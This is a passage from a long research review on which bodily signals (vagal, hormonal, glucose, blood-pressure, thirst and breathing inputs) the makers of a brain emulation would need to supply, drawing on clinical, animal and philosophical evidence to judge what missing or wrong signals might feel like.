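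National health registers are better for detecting serious mental illness. *Vagotomy and the risk of mental disorders* (2021) used Danish records of 113,086 people with ulcers, 5,408 of whom had a vagotomy. The vagotomy patients' overall rate of mental disorders needing hospital contact was 10 percent higher than that of the other ulcer patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate was significantly higher, by 22 percent, after truncal vagotomy, while patients who had a highly selective vagotomy had about the same rate as those without a vagotomy.

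*A vagal influence on schizophrenia?* (Richter, Skibicka and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,833 Swedish vagotomy patients with 17,666 people matched for age, sex and type of ulcer. Vagotomy as a whole did not significantly change the risk of schizophrenia and related psychoses. But the rate was 60 percent higher after truncal vagotomy and 25 percent lower after selective vagotomy. Richter and colleagues suggest that the vagal branches to abdominal organs other than the stomach may matter for schizophrenia.

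Differences between the patients are at least as likely an explanation. Surgeons tended to use truncal vagotomy on older and sicker people, and the truncal patients in this study had more illnesses beforehand and died sooner. If healthier people received the selective operation, that would also explain its apparent benefit. This benefit was implausibly large at first, with the selective group's rate of schizophrenia ten years after surgery only about a third of the comparison group's. Matching and statistical adjustments reduce this problem but cannot remove it. The whole vagotomy group also had only 87 cases.

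Even if the truncal results are real, the added risk is small. In the Danish study, 93 percent of vagotomy patients had no later hospital contact for a mental disorder, so losing the gut's vagal signals does not cause obvious, constant distress in most people. But milder discomfort would not appear in a hospital register, and these patients' brains still received gut signals through the spinal cord and hormones.

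Researchers have also studied Parkinson's disease after vagotomy, because a misfolded protein linked to the disease may spread from the gut to the brain along the vagus. *The underlying mechanism of prodromal PD* reports that, in the Danish data, people who had a truncal vagotomy developed Parkinson's at about half the usual rate when followed for more than 20 years, but their rate over the whole period was not significantly lower. *The gastrointestinal tract and Parkinson's disease* describes three registry studies with conflicting results. If vagotomy does protect against Parkinson's, the benefit would come from blocking the protein's route and not from removing nerve signals, so it would not be a reason to silence an emulation's vagus.

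### Removing only the gut's signals in rats

Vagotomy cuts the brain's outgoing commands as well as its incoming signals. In *Neural Pathway for Gut Feelings*, Krieger, Asker and colleagues (2022) avoided this by injecting rats' vagal sensory ganglia with a toxin that attaches to cells that have a receptor for a gut hormone. This destroyed most of the sensory neurons serving the gut but left the outgoing fibres intact. The rats' weight and daily food intake did not change.

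Male rats without these neurons were less anxious. They startled less at loud noises and were quicker to eat an unfamiliar food. Females were also quicker to eat the food, although the effect did not last as long, and their startle response was normal. The researchers also tested the rats in an open arena and a raised maze, where anxious rats avoid exposed areas. Those results are harder to interpret because the toxin changed how much the rats moved.

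When Krieger and colleagues instead activated the vagal fibres from the stomach and upper intestine, rats avoided exposed areas more and hesitated longer before eating new food. Eating after a fast had a similar effect, and silencing the fibres blocked that effect. The lasting reduction in anxiety in males seemed to depend on stronger inhibition in the central amygdala, because a drug that blocked this inhibition restored normal anxiety.

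Other methods have given broadly similar results. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* reports that rats were also less anxious after surgery that removed vagal signals from below the diaphragm. In mice with inflamed bowels, both surgery and the toxin reduced anxiety in three out of four tests, according to *Gastric vagal afferent signaling to the basolateral amygdala mediates anxiety-like behaviors*. The toxin had a milder effect, perhaps because it spares about a fifth of the gut's sensory fibres, or because surgery also removes outgoing fibres.

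The rat studies make it less likely that silent gut fibres would frighten an emulation, but the missing signals may cause other problems. Richter and colleagues cite earlier work in which rats without these signals reacted more strongly to dopamine-stimulating drugs and were worse at filtering out irrelevant sensations. A calmer emulation could therefore still have trouble thinking, and its makers would miss this if they asked only about distress.

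### Blocking the vagus in awake people

Experiments by Abraham Guz and colleagues are more relevant to breathing because they blocked the vagus nerve above the lungs and heart. In *Heroic experiments in man by Abraham Guz*, Noble describes being one of the volunteers. An anaesthetist injected local anaesthetic at the base of the skull, which also blocked signals from the carotid bodies. Noble and the second volunteer, John Widdicombe, noticed no change in how normal breathing felt, and their breathing pattern stayed the same.

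With full lungs, Noble could normally hold his breath for 100 seconds. During the block, he lasted 230 seconds and turned blue, so the team gave Widdicombe pure oxygen, and his time rose from 110 to 215 seconds. Both times roughly doubled, whereas Parkes reports a tripling for three volunteers. Widdicombe also rebreathed a mixture of 7 percent carbon dioxide and 93 percent oxygen, which became distressing without the block. During the block, he continued to a carbon dioxide level of 70 mmHg without distress, and Guz stopped the test only for safety.

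This seems to contradict the evidence that lung inflation relieves air hunger. If vagal signals only brought relief, blocking them should have made a breath-hold with full lungs feel worse. The result is also hard to reconcile with the finding that midbrain neurons in cats fired constantly after researchers cut both vagus nerves.

The difference may have arisen partly because the block removed the carotid signals and so lowered the drive to breathe. Widdicombe's breathing did respond less to carbon dioxide during the block. But the oxygen would already have reduced the carotid bodies' activity, so the lost signals probably explain only part of the difference. Noble adds that Widdicombe's peak ventilation was lower, and that heavy breathing is itself unpleasant.

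The vagus also carries signals that can make breathing feel worse. Some come from C-fibres, thin nerve fibres that respond to irritation and chemical changes in the lungs. *The pulmonary effects of intravenous adenosine in asthmatic subjects* notes that healthy people became more breathless during exercise after inhaling a substance that makes C-fibres more sensitive. In patients who were already short of breath, blocking both vagus nerves reduced the breathlessness but did not eliminate it. The paper calls the overall evidence on C-fibres inconclusive. Guz also found that patients being treated for air around the lung immediately breathed faster when a lung collapsed, though he did not repeat this with the vagus blocked.

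The volunteers also kept some signals that an emulation might lack. They could feel their chests move, and in the rebreathing test they could breathe as much as they liked. In the ventilator experiments where inflating the lungs relieved air hunger, by contrast, the breaths were too small to satisfy the drive to breathe. Noble says that nobody has tried limiting a person's breathing during a vagal block, and that test would matter most here. Noble felt considerable distress when a partial dose of curare weakened his own breathing muscles, and a ventilator relieved it, but his vagus was working normally at the time.

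The volunteers' normal breathing is probably the most useful result for an emulation. It suggests that losing vagal signals is tolerable when the drive to breathe is ordinary and something else, perhaps the chest wall, signals that breaths are arriving. It also fits the subtraction model, in which a low drive causes little air hunger. But the block was brief and involved very few volunteers. Noble was also one of the two people who felt no distress in Campbell's paralysis experiment, so these two surprising results are less independent than they appear.

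### Sending artificial pulses

Vagus nerve stimulation tests what happens when the brain receives signals that no organ produced. A surgeon places a pulse generator under the skin below the left collarbone and wraps its lead around the left vagus nerve in the neck. *The Pharmacoresistant Epilepsy* explains that surgeons prefer the left side because the right vagus directly supplies the heart's natural pacemaker. The generator switches on and off periodically. Its pulses probably reach the nucleus of the solitary tract first, and from there affect the locus coeruleus, the thalamus and the emotional circuits.

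An electrical pulse excites thick, myelinated fibres (those with an insulating sheath) at lower currents than thin, unmyelinated ones. The fibres that signal lung volume are large and myelinated, so a stimulator could easily activate them, and it seems to do so in pigs. *In-vivo application of low frequency alternating currents on porcine cervical vagus nerve* reports that stimulating the nerve slowed breathing through the Hering–Breuer reflex, which lung inflation normally triggers. An electrical pulse also makes many fibres fire at the same moment, whereas fibres from a real organ fire at different times.

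Vagus nerve stimulation makes some patients breathless, although it might be expected to make breathing more comfortable. Panebianco, Rigby and Marson, in *Vagus nerve stimulation for focal seizures*, list hoarseness, cough, breathlessness, pain, tingling, nausea and headache as the main adverse effects. Hoarseness and breathlessness were more likely at high stimulation levels. The hoarseness occurs because the vagus also supplies the muscles of the larynx. The breathlessness might come from tightening of these muscles or from activity in the lungs' C-fibres, but the side-effect reports cannot distinguish between these causes.

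Most patients tolerate the pulses. Across studies, up to 68 percent had side effects from stimulation, but nearly 98 percent of these effects were mild or moderate, according to *Late-onset jaw and teeth pain mimicking trigeminal neuralgia*. Of the 45 patients at one hospital described in *Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Drug Resistant Epilepsy*, 22 percent became hoarse and 9 percent coughed, often only while the generator was on.

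#### Epilepsy

The pulses also affect the brain. *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Therapy in Epilepsy* describes a blinded trial of 114 people with focal seizures that medication had not controlled. Over 14 weeks, seizures fell by 31 percent with high stimulation and 11 percent with low stimulation. *Efficacy and safety of VNS therapy or continued medication management* pooled three randomised trials and found a similar advantage of 18 percentage points, but stimulation did not make patients more likely to become seizure-free. An emulation's makers should not assume that a meaningless vagal signal would have no effect on the brain.

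#### The RECOVER trial in depression

The evidence in depression is weaker. In an earlier trial of 235 people, 15 percent improved substantially after ten weeks of stimulation, compared with 10 percent after a sham treatment, but the difference was not significant. *Vagus nerve stimulation (VNS)* argues that ten weeks was too short and the current probably too low.

The RECOVER trial was larger and longer. *Vagus nerve stimulation in treatment-resistant depression*, by Conway, Aaronson and colleagues, reports on 493 adults who all had the device implanted. The researchers randomly chose whose device to switch on for the first 12 months. The main outcome was the share of months 3 to 12 in which a patient's score on a standard depression scale was at least 50 percent better than at the start. Stimulation did no better than sham treatment on this measure.

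Several secondary measures did favour stimulation, including patients' own ratings and the overall judgements of clinicians who met them. These results are suggestive, but patients could have guessed that the device was on from throat sensations or hoarseness, and clinicians could have guessed from hearing the hoarseness. Off-site raters, who assessed patients by telephone, also recorded more partial improvement with stimulation on one scale. WashU's *Vagus nerve stimulation relieves severe depression* notes that everyone knew their device would be on after a year, and this hope may have helped the sham group and so narrowed the difference between the groups.

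Conway, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Durability of the benefit of vagus nerve stimulation*, found that about 80 percent of the patients who had benefited after one year still did after two. The second year had no comparison group, so this result cannot show that stimulation caused the benefit. The data are more informative about tolerance, as only 28 of the 249 people assigned to active stimulation lacked an assessment at 12 months. However, breathlessness was significantly more common with active stimulation than with sham.

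#### What tolerance of the pulses proves

A regular train of pulses doesn't resemble the signal from any organ, so these patients show that unnatural vagal activity can be bearable, even over years. This is evidence against the strongest version of the mismatch model, in which any unexpected signal from the body would cause distress.

It does not show that pulses can replace the natural signals. The patients' right vagus nerve was untouched, and their left still carried ordinary signals from the lungs, heart and gut, at least while the generator was off. Doctors could also adjust the current to suit each patient. An emulation that received only pulses, without breaks, would be in a very different condition. The patients were also severely ill and hoped for relief, which may have made them more willing to tolerate discomfort.

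### Choosing signals for an emulation

**Silence**, or sending no vagus signals, is the simplest choice. For the gut fibres, human and rat evidence suggests that silence would be tolerable, though it might weaken the startle response or make distractions harder to ignore. The makers could check for both effects by comparing the emulation with measurements of the original person. For the lung fibres, silence would probably cause air hunger whenever the drive to breathe rises. Commands to the phrenic nerve might also have longer inhalations and a slower rhythm, as in animals with a blocked vagus. But Noble's and Widdicombe's breathing pattern did not change during the block, so a normal rhythm would not prove that lung signals were reaching the brain. If the emulation reported air hunger that eased when the makers briefly added an inflation signal, they would know that silence was the cause.

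A constant lung signal might relieve some air hunger, but the brainstem could respond as though the lungs were permanently inflated. If it did, the phrenic commands would pause when the signal started and resume when it stopped, most likely during sleep. Activating the gut fibres made Krieger's rats more anxious and less hungry, so a constant gut signal that was too fast might make an emulation uneasy and less interested in simulated food.

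**Recorded nerve signals** seem a more natural replacement, but nobody can yet record the whole vagus nerve in a person. Macefield, Bain and colleagues (2025), in *Microelectrode recordings from the human cervical vagus nerve during maximal breath‐holds*, guided a fine needle electrode into the right vagus of 20 awake people. Each recording combined the activity of several fibres near the tip, and could include commands from the brain as well as signals to it. The share of activity that followed the heartbeat ranged from about 2 percent to over 80 percent depending on where the electrode was, even within one person. The researchers moved the electrode until they found a rhythm, so their recordings are not a random sample of the nerve.

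Even a perfect recording could not respond to changes in the emulation. Macefield and colleagues found that vagal activity followed breathing more closely when people took slow, deep breaths. A recording of quiet breathing would continue unchanged if the emulation became frightened or tried to breathe deeply. This might not cause air hunger, since people on ventilators get relief from breaths they do not control. The lack of response would show as vagal input that stayed the same while the emulation's commands to its heart and lungs changed. If the recording was short and repeated, brain activity might also jump each time it restarted.

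**Signals from simulated organs** could respond to the emulation's commands. Camara, Filippetti and Sel describe the brain and organs as a continuous closed loop in *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness*, with brain activity that follows the heartbeat, each breath and the stomach's rhythm of about three cycles a minute. Only this option would restore the loop, but errors in the simulation could then grow. If fear sped up a simulated heart and the heart's signals caused more fear, both could keep rising. A delay in the loop could make breathing commands and lung signals oscillate. The makers could identify either fault by replacing the live organ signal with a steady one for a few seconds and checking whether the rising fear or the oscillation stopped.

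The best choice may differ between branches. Simulated signals are most valuable for the lungs, where the evidence for relief is strongest, and a constant stretch signal could serve as a backup. The gut fibres could start silent or at a low resting rate while the makers test the other branches. The makers should change one branch at a time. If they silenced the gut and lung fibres together, the first change might make the emulation calmer while the second made it short of breath, and a single rating of overall comfort could hide both effects.

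## Choosing which heart, gut and blood signals to supply

Many of the body's signals bypass the vagus nerve. Hormones and glucose reach the brain in the blood, the bladder's signals travel through the spinal cord, and the main pressure sensors in the neck use the glossopharyngeal nerve. The makers of an emulation have to choose a value for each of these too. They can start by asking how the brain responds to a value of zero, which means that nothing is wrong if it comes from the bladder, but that the person is starving or bleeding if it comes from some other signals.

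### Leptin and constant hunger

Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, and its level in the blood reflects how much energy the body has stored. In the hypothalamus, leptin excites POMC neurons, which reduce appetite, and inhibits AgRP neurons, which increase it. *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* explains that leptin falls during fasting, which weakens both effects and makes the person hungrier. An emulation with leptin set to zero would receive the most extreme form of this starvation signal.

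Some children are born without working leptin. Saeed, Khanam and colleagues (2023), in *High morbidity and mortality in children with untreated congenital deficiency of leptin*, studied 145 severely obese children in Pakistan, of whom 92 had this condition, 32 had a faulty leptin receptor, and 21 had a fault further along the same pathway. The children demanded food constantly, and cried or became aggressive if someone refused it. Those with leptin or receptor faults also woke at night and demanded more. Hunger was severe in 84 percent of the children without working leptin, and it began at about four months of age on average.

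A normal leptin value would not guarantee a normal appetite. The children with faulty receptors had about ten times as much leptin in their blood as lean children, yet 79 percent of them were severely hungry. *Severe Early-Onset Obesity Due to Bioinactive Leptin Caused by a p.N103K Mutation* describes a brother and sister whose blood contained a form of leptin that did not work. Injections of working leptin quickly improved their eating behaviour. The makers should therefore check that the leptin value quietens the emulated AgRP neurons. If it does not, they could reduce the neurons' activity directly.

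Strong hunger does not always involve suffering. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that mice came to prefer a food if researchers had stimulated their AgRP neurons just before offering it. The neurons seem to make eating more rewarding, and *Hypothalamic obesity* notes that people with faults in the leptin pathway find food highly rewarding. But an emulation with no simulated food would have the drive to eat without ever getting the reward. It would be in a similar position to the children when someone refused them food, which is when they became most upset.

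Leptin is one of the easier signals to supply. It mostly tracks fat stores, which change slowly, so a constant value at the person's usual level should be enough.

### Glucose

Glucose excites some neurons in the brain and inhibits others. *Remembrance of things past* (McCrimmon, 2022) describes how these neurons are thought to work. When glucose falls, a glucose-excited neuron makes less ATP, the cell's fuel. Potassium channels in its membrane then open, and the neuron stops firing. As a result, it releases less GABA, a chemical that restrains the body's emergency response. Meanwhile, glucose-inhibited neurons fire faster and release glutamate, which promotes the response. A glucose value of zero would therefore promote the emergency response through both groups.

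The safe range for blood glucose is narrow. *Challenges in Modelling Hypoglycaemia-Associated Autonomic Failure* reports that the pancreas of a person without diabetes releases less insulin when blood glucose falls below 4.5 millimoles per litre. It starts to release glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, below 3.8, and the stress hormone system responds below 3.7. According to *Glucose as fuel for HPA axis regulation*, people with low glucose first become nervous and anxious, then confused and tired as the brain runs short of fuel.

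Animal experiments suggest that the brain's own sensors trigger much of this response. *Brain glucose sensing, glucokinase and neural control of metabolism and islet function* (Ogunnowo-Bada, Heeley and colleagues, 2014) describes dogs whose hormonal response was weaker when researchers kept the brain's glucose supply normal as blood glucose fell. In rats, researchers set off the response by giving one part of the hypothalamus a form of glucose that cells cannot burn.

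The rat experiment suggests that supplying the right glucose value may not be enough. Many of the sensors respond to the ATP a cell makes from glucose, not to glucose itself. An emulation with a perfect glucose value could still be in a state of alarm if the model left out how its neurons burn glucose. Its makers would then have to set the ATP level in these neurons, or their firing rates, directly.

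The blood and the brain need separate glucose values. Ogunnowo-Bada and colleagues estimate that the level inside the brain is 10 to 30 percent of the level in the blood, so with blood glucose at 5 millimoles per litre, the fluid around the neurons should contain about 0.5 to 1.5. If a programmer used the brain's value for the blood, the sensors in the vein that leads to the liver would signal a severe shortage through the vagus nerve.

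Lactate might calm the glucose sensors, since the brain can use it as fuel. *Lactate infusion as therapeutical intervention* cites several studies in which it suppressed both the hormonal response to low glucose and the symptoms. But lactate can also trigger panic, so correcting the glucose value would be safer.

A low-glucose alarm is less certain to distress an emulation. When blood sugar is low, adrenaline causes sweating, shaking and a pounding heart, but an emulation may have no organs for adrenaline to act on. Confusion occurs because neurons lack fuel, which emulated neurons do not need unless the model makes them slow down without it. That would leave hunger and whatever the hypothalamic alarm feels like on its own, which nobody has measured. Supplying a constant normal glucose value avoids the question, with the minor loss of the small dips that seem to precede meals.

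### Arterial pressure

Baroreceptors are nerve endings in the walls of large arteries that fire faster when blood pressure stretches the wall. The best known are in the carotid sinus, a slight widening of the main artery in the neck. In *Blood Pressure Management in Afferent Baroreflex Failure*, Biaggioni, Shibao and colleagues (2019) explain that baroreceptor signals reach the nucleus of the solitary tract and from there inhibit the rostral ventrolateral medulla. This brainstem area drives the sympathetic nerves, which speed up the heart and narrow the blood vessels. A baroreceptor signal of zero therefore removes the inhibition and increases sympathetic drive.

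Some people lose these signals when surgery or radiotherapy damages the nerves in the neck. Without them, nothing restrains the cortex's influence on the sympathetic nerves, and even minor stress can sharply raise heart rate and blood pressure. When surgery causes sudden loss of the nerves on both sides, nausea, headache, sweating, anxiety and rapidly changing emotions often accompany these surges. Patients with radiation damage, which develops over years, have fewer emotional symptoms. *The Diagnosis and Treatment of Baroreflex Failure* (Robertson, 1993) also reported emotional instability among 11 patients.

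Familial dysautonomia, an inherited disease, impairs the same signals from birth. *Experience With Dexmedetomidine Use in the Treatment of Dysautonomic Crisis* reports that emotional or physical stress usually triggers the disease's crises. *Norepinephrine transporter defects lead to sympathetic hyperactivity in Familial Dysautonomia models* reports that patients' behaviour during a crisis resembles an anxiety attack.

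These cases are a good reason not to leave the pressure fibres silent, but they do not show what causes the anxiety. Patients might be reacting to a pounding heart, which an emulation without a heart would not have. Or the overactive brainstem might unsettle the rest of the brain directly, in which case lacking a heart would not help. Some evidence also suggests that brief silence is bearable. Guz's nerve block covered both of the nerves that carry pressure signals, so it probably silenced most of those signals, yet his volunteers found breath-holding less distressing than usual.

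The riskiest design would be a virtual body with a heart but no blood-pressure sensors. Any stress could make the simulated heart pound, and the emulation would feel the pounding with nothing to slow the heart down.

A constant baroreceptor signal would probably restore much of the brake. Biaggioni and colleagues cite studies in which long-term electrical stimulation of the carotid baroreceptors lowered blood pressure in some forms of hypertension. But a constant signal could not strengthen during a surge, as a natural one does. Researchers have built a "bionic baroreflex", a mathematical copy of the reflex, and tried it in animals and in people with spinal cord injuries. An emulation with a simulated heart would need something similar.

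The makers of an emulation could test whether it lacks the baroreceptor signals that normally restrain blood pressure by recording from the rostral ventrolateral medulla. In patients who have lost these signals, blood pressure surges under mental stress and returns to normal during sleep. An emulation with the same fault should have large bursts of activity in this region during a difficult task and few during sleep.

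### Thirst has two triggers

Thirst depends mainly on how concentrated the blood is, which the brain measures itself. *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes two small structures near one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities that detect sodium and overall concentration. These structures pass the signal to the insula and the cingulate cortex, where it contributes to the feeling of thirst.

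*Hyponatremia in the intensive care unit* reports that a rise in blood concentration of 5 to 10 milliosmoles per kilogram is enough to make a person thirsty. The normal concentration is around 290, so an error of 2 to 3 percent could leave an emulation thirsty for as long as it ran. A value of zero would suppress thirst because it would look like extremely dilute blood, but it would be unusable because neurons need sodium around them to fire.

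Leaving out the sensors is different from setting their input to zero, but it also seems to produce no sensation. *Type D Adipsia with Severe Hypernatremia* explains that people with damage to these sensors don't notice when they are dehydrated. This is dangerous for a living person but would be harmless for an emulation, which cannot become dehydrated.

Low blood volume also causes thirst, by a separate route. *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors in the Central Control* puts the threshold at a loss of about 3 percent of the blood plasma. Baroreceptors fire less when volume falls, so a complete absence of baroreceptor signals could resemble a severe haemorrhage and might make an emulation thirsty even if its sodium value is correct. The two routes can fail separately. *When Thirst Ceases to Exist* describes a type of absent thirst in which patients respond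 weakly to concentrated blood but often still release the water-saving hormone vasopressin when their blood pressure falls.

Angiotensin II, a hormone that rises when blood volume is low, adds to the effect. *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis* reports that it can activate the same neurons as concentrated salt, so a low value is the safe choice. Low blood volume can also cause a craving for salt, but this may take days to appear, so it could go unseen in a short trial run.

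### A full bladder and a full gut

Stretch sensors in the bladder fire faster as it fills, and their signals enter the lower spinal cord, so an absence of signals indicates an empty bladder. People with complete spinal cord injuries usually lose the normal urge to urinate rather than feeling it constantly.

Camara and colleagues describe an experiment in which people drank a large amount of water and their mood worsened as they felt fuller, whether or not they had an eating disorder. Vagotomy patients mostly tolerated the loss of gut signals, so there is little reason to expect their absence to cause alarm in a disembodied brain.

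For these organs, the danger comes from simulating them badly. If a programmer added a bladder that filled at the normal rate but gave the emulation no way to empty it, the urge to urinate would keep growing. Unless the makers wanted a complete virtual body, they could leave both signals at or near zero.

### Would missing signals dull feeling instead?

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that feeling itself would weaken or disappear in an emulation without a body. If so, the emulation would not have normal feelings about abnormal signals, as we have assumed so far that it would. In *I sync, therefore I am*, Young, Ericson and Schooler (2026) quote a patient of the French physician Paul Sollier who could barely sense his own heartbeat or breath and said, "I do not feel myself alive."

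The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that feelings arise from the brain's representation of the body. Gallagher (2024), in *Phenomenology and interoception*, describes Damasio's reply to the thought experiment of a brain kept alive in a vat. Damasio argues that the brain would need the right hormones, and inputs like those from real organs, to have normal experiences. Anyone who supplied these would have built a substitute body, and so conceded that the brain needs one.

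Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli argue that a living brain is always active, rather than waiting for inputs, and that the brain and body continually regulate each other. A recording of bodily signals would therefore not be enough. Young and colleagues cite them for the stronger conclusion that a brain cut off from this exchange with the body could not be conscious.

In Anil Seth's predictive account, an emotion is the brain's best guess about what is causing changes in the body, and the brain makes these guesses to keep the body alive. On this view, a brain with nothing to regulate would have lost what its emotions are about. Seth has also argued that consciousness may depend on being alive. If so, an emulation would feel nothing, even with a virtual body.

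These arguments give the makers a good reason to supply signals that respond to the emulation, but less reason to think that an emulation without them would be free of distress. Damasio claims that normal experience needs something like a body, but an abnormal experience could still be terrible. Suffering would be impossible only if the emulation had no consciousness at all, and that claim has the least direct evidence.

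Young and colleagues suggest an imperfect real example of brain tissue cut off from the body. To stop severe seizures, surgeons sometimes disconnect one half of the brain but leave its blood supply intact. The isolated half produces slow waves like those of deep sleep, even while the patient is awake. However, the operation also cuts it off from the brainstem and thalamus, which keep the cortex awake. An emulation would still have both, so we can learn little from this example about the loss of the body alone.

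The brain might also produce some of the missing sensations itself. Gallagher notes that people often feel a phantom arm when an anaesthetic blocks the arm's nerves, and that some people born without a limb feel a phantom limb too. Nobody knows whether a brain with no bodily input would produce a phantom body, or whether that body would feel comfortable.

### Emotion in people who have lost bodily signals

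Spinal cord injury provides the oldest test of the dulling theory. In 1966 George Hohmann, a psychologist who was paraplegic, published interviews with 25 men who had spinal injuries. Many said their fear and anger had become weaker, especially men with higher injuries, who had lost more sensation. One described "a mental kind of anger". But the men were comparing their feelings with memories from before the injury, and age or a quieter life might explain some of the change.

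In 1988, Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues ran a better-controlled study, with comparison groups that included wheelchair users without spinal injuries. People with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions, and some said their emotions were stronger than before their injury. This suggests that signals from below the neck may add to an emotion but are not necessary for one. The ventilator experiments found that people with the highest injuries also felt air hunger.

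Pure autonomic failure damages the nerves that carry commands from the brain to the heart and blood vessels, according to Biaggioni and colleagues. The sensory nerves can still carry signals from the body to the brain, but the heart no longer races when the person is frightened, so there are fewer changes to signal. Hugo Critchley and colleagues found in 2001 that these patients described slightly weaker emotions than healthy people did. A 2004 study by Heims and colleagues found that their social and motivational functioning did not depend critically on this bodily feedback.

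These patients also lack the stress-triggered surges of people who have lost their pressure signals. Losing the outgoing commands seems to dull emotion slightly, while losing the incoming signals can make it volatile. An emulation without a body would lose both. Familial dysautonomia comes closest to this combination, since it reduces the number of sensory and sympathetic neurons. Its patients still have crises, so the dulling may not offset the alarm in an emulation.

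A heart transplant cuts the nerves to the heart. In a Viennese study from 1992, Bunzel and colleagues interviewed 47 recipients, and about four in five said their personality had not changed. Only three thought the new heart had changed them. Personality is not the same as strength of feeling, but heart recipients clearly still feel distress. In Flume's breath-holding experiment, they became distressed sooner than healthy people.

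All of these patients kept many bodily signals. People with spinal injuries still have a vagus nerve and hormones, people with autonomic failure still have most of their sensory nerves, and transplant recipients still have signals from their arteries, lungs and gut. The evidence shows that losing some signals dulls emotion slightly or not at all, but it cannot rule out a much larger effect from losing all of them.

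### Heartbeat and breathing rhythms

The brain receives a regular beat from the heart as well as information about blood pressure. Electrodes on the scalp detect a small brain response to each beat, usually 200 to 600 milliseconds after the heart's main electrical signal. Young and colleagues report that this response grows when people pay attention to their bodies. While the heart is contracting, people notice sounds, sights and touches less, but they rate emotional stimuli as more intense.

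The heartbeat response does not by itself show that the brain is conscious of its body. Camara and colleagues cite a study in which it helped to distinguish conscious from unconscious patients after a coma, but they warn that results vary with the method and that changes in the response may partly reflect the heart's own reaction to arousing events.

Breathing has an even wider effect. *Human forebrain neural synchronization and entrainment to breathing*, published in May 2026, reports recordings from electrodes inside the brains of people having surgery for epilepsy. According to an earlier version of the paper, activity at 366 of 1,236 recording sites (30 percent) followed breathing while eight patients were awake. The researchers then recorded from patients who were anaesthetised, paralysed and on a ventilator. Activity at 167 sites (14 percent) followed the ventilator.

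This shows that the rhythm of breathing can drive brain activity even when the brain does not control that rhythm. When the researchers slowed the ventilator and enlarged each breath in five patients, keeping minute ventilation and carbon dioxide the same, the share of sites that followed the breaths rose from 18 to 45 percent. *Global coordination of brain activity by the breathing cycle* (2025) attributes much of the synchrony to air moving through the nose, but the Iowa patients' brains still followed their breathing when a tube in the windpipe bypassed the nose. Simulated lung signals might therefore reproduce some of the effect without a simulated nose.

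None of this shows that losing a rhythm is unpleasant. The patients on the ventilator were unconscious, and the researchers did not ask anyone how synchrony felt. Young and colleagues argue that disturbed rhythms accompany many psychiatric disorders, but a disorder could cause a disturbed rhythm as easily as result from one. They also suggest that synchrony becomes harmful above an optimal range.

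The little evidence on comfort suggests the opposite. Children who could not sense carbon dioxide held their breath for a long time without discomfort, even though their breathing rhythm had stopped. Many people with continuous-flow heart pumps live for years with little or no pulse, though their own hearts usually still beat weakly. Brian Dlouhy, who led the Iowa study, told the University of Iowa (2026) that in some sudden deaths during sleep, the brain's alarm fails to respond when breathing stops. Losing a rhythm, then, evidently does not always wake or distress a sleeping brain.

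A missing heartbeat is therefore more likely to change how an emulation perceives things than to make it suffer. If the makers supply a pressure signal anyway, they could add a pulse to it with little extra work. They should compare the emulation's mood with and without the pulse before assuming it helps.

### What to supply

Arterial pressure, glucose and leptin should come first, because a zero on any of them resembles an emergency. Blood concentration needs an accurate value because a small upward error causes thirst. The effects in the table are inferences from people and animals.

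| Signal | How the brain receives it | Likely effect of zero | Strength of evidence | What to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leptin | A hormone that acts on the hypothalamus | Constant, intense hunger | Strong in children born without it; unknown after sudden loss in adults | A constant value at the person's usual level |
| Glucose | Sensors in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and near the liver | An emergency response, with hunger and perhaps anxiety | Strong for the response; weak for distress without a body | Constant values, set separately for blood and brain fluid |
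| Arterial pressure | Stretch sensors, through the glossopharyngeal and vagus nerves | Unrestrained reactions to stress, perhaps with anxiety and thirst | Moderate, from patients with damaged nerves | A constant value at least; a changing one if there is a simulated heart |
| Blood concentration | Sensors inside the brain | No thirst, but neurons could not fire without sodium | Moderate, from patients with damaged sensors | An accurate constant value |
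| Angiotensin II | A hormone that acts on the brain's thirst sensors | Probably less thirst | Indirect | A low constant value |
| Bladder fullness | Stretch sensors, through the spinal cord | No urge to urinate | Moderate, from people with spinal injuries | Zero, unless the emulation can empty a simulated bladder |
| Gut distension | Stretch sensors, through the vagus nerve and spinal cord | Little or no distress | Moderate, from vagotomy patients and rats | Zero or a low constant value |
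| Heartbeat rhythm | Mainly pressure sensors that fire with each beat | Slightly altered perception; no known distress | Weak | A changing value if convenient |

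## Can the brain be left to adapt?

The makers of an emulation would probably get some of these values wrong at first. If the brain soon got used to the errors, the makers could accept some early discomfort and wait for it to pass. A few patients on ventilators adapted within days to a large rise in carbon dioxide. But one paralysed man was short of breath for most of a month, and breathlessness in lung disease can last for years.

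### Adapting to more carbon dioxide

In *Air hunger* (1996), Bloch-Salisbury and colleagues studied four people who depended on ventilators. They slowly added carbon dioxide to the patients' air, raising the end-tidal level from 27 to 41 mmHg over one to three days, while the size and rate of the breaths stayed the same. Before, during and after this period, they briefly raised carbon dioxide further and asked the patients to rate their air hunger.

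While the patients' resting level was high, they needed about 15 mmHg more carbon dioxide to give the same rating. Their sensitivity had therefore shifted as much as their resting level, which amounts to full adaptation. The adaptation probably reversed when the resting level came down, since the review plots the ratings from before and after the exposure as a single line.

This result is encouraging, but an emulation's makers could not rely on adaptation for most errors. The patients started at an unusually low level and ended at a normal one, so the experiment does not show that anyone can get used to 55 mmHg. The level also rose gradually, which shows that people can avoid air hunger during a slow change but gives little evidence about whether severe air hunger fades once it has begun. Because the ventilator kept filling the patients' lungs, the experiment did not test adaptation to missing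 lung signals.

### Nerve cells or kidneys?

When carbon dioxide stays high for days, the kidneys retain bicarbonate, which offsets some of the acid. The same carbon dioxide level then excites the chemoreceptors less. An emulation has no kidneys unless its makers simulate them. If the patients adapted only in this way, an emulation with a fixed bicarbonate value would never adapt.

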